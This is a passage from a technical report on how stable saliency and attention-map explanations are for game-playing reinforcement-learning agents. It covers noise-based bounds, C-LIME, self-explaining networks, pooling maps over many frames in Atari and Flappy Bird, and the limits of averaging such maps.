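Here $\nabla f_{\max}$ is the size of the model's largest gradient and $\sigma$ is the amount of noise. With a largest gradient of 0.2, the limit is 2 for a $\sigma$ of 0.05 and 1 for a $\sigma$ of 0.1. The same limit applies to C-LIME, a version of LIME. More noise makes the map more stable, but the map then describes frames less like the ones the agent normally sees. Saulières describes work on game-playing agents that used the same idea to clean up Grad-CAM maps and grouped similar states with common attention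 so people had fewer maps to examine.

Another approach is to train a model to have stable explanations. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, presents classifiers designed partly for stability. Other researchers later found small input changes that drastically changed such a classifier's explanation but not its output. Like built-in attention, this approach would require a new agent.

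Pooling maps over many frames, as Beylier and colleagues do, has the most direct evidence in games. If the random errors in their 50 maps were independent, averaging would reduce them by a factor of about seven. Neighbouring frames tend to share errors, so the frames should come from different parts of the game. Beylier and colleagues used the same 50 frames throughout training, so any change in the average comes from the agent. They got similar results when they collected new frames each time.

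Their main findings in the Atari games also held when they used gradient and perturbation maps instead. Agreement between such different methods makes a finding less likely to be an artefact of one of them.

Pooled maps do not explain individual decisions. Beylier and colleagues use only frames in which every object is present and none overlap, which could leave out some critical moments. Their results also do not show how much individual maps vary around the average. Published measurements of this variation in game-playing agents are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. One way to measure it would be to compare how much maps differ between two consecutive Flappy Bird frames with the same action and nearly equal advantages, and how much they differ when the map of a single frame is recomputed.

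Averaging explanations across frames also cannot correct an error that occurs in every frame. If a mask alternates between the upper and lower pipe edges, the average will show that both matter. But if the agent can always use one edge when the other is blurred, blurring them separately will give both a score of zero in every frame, so their averages will also be zero.
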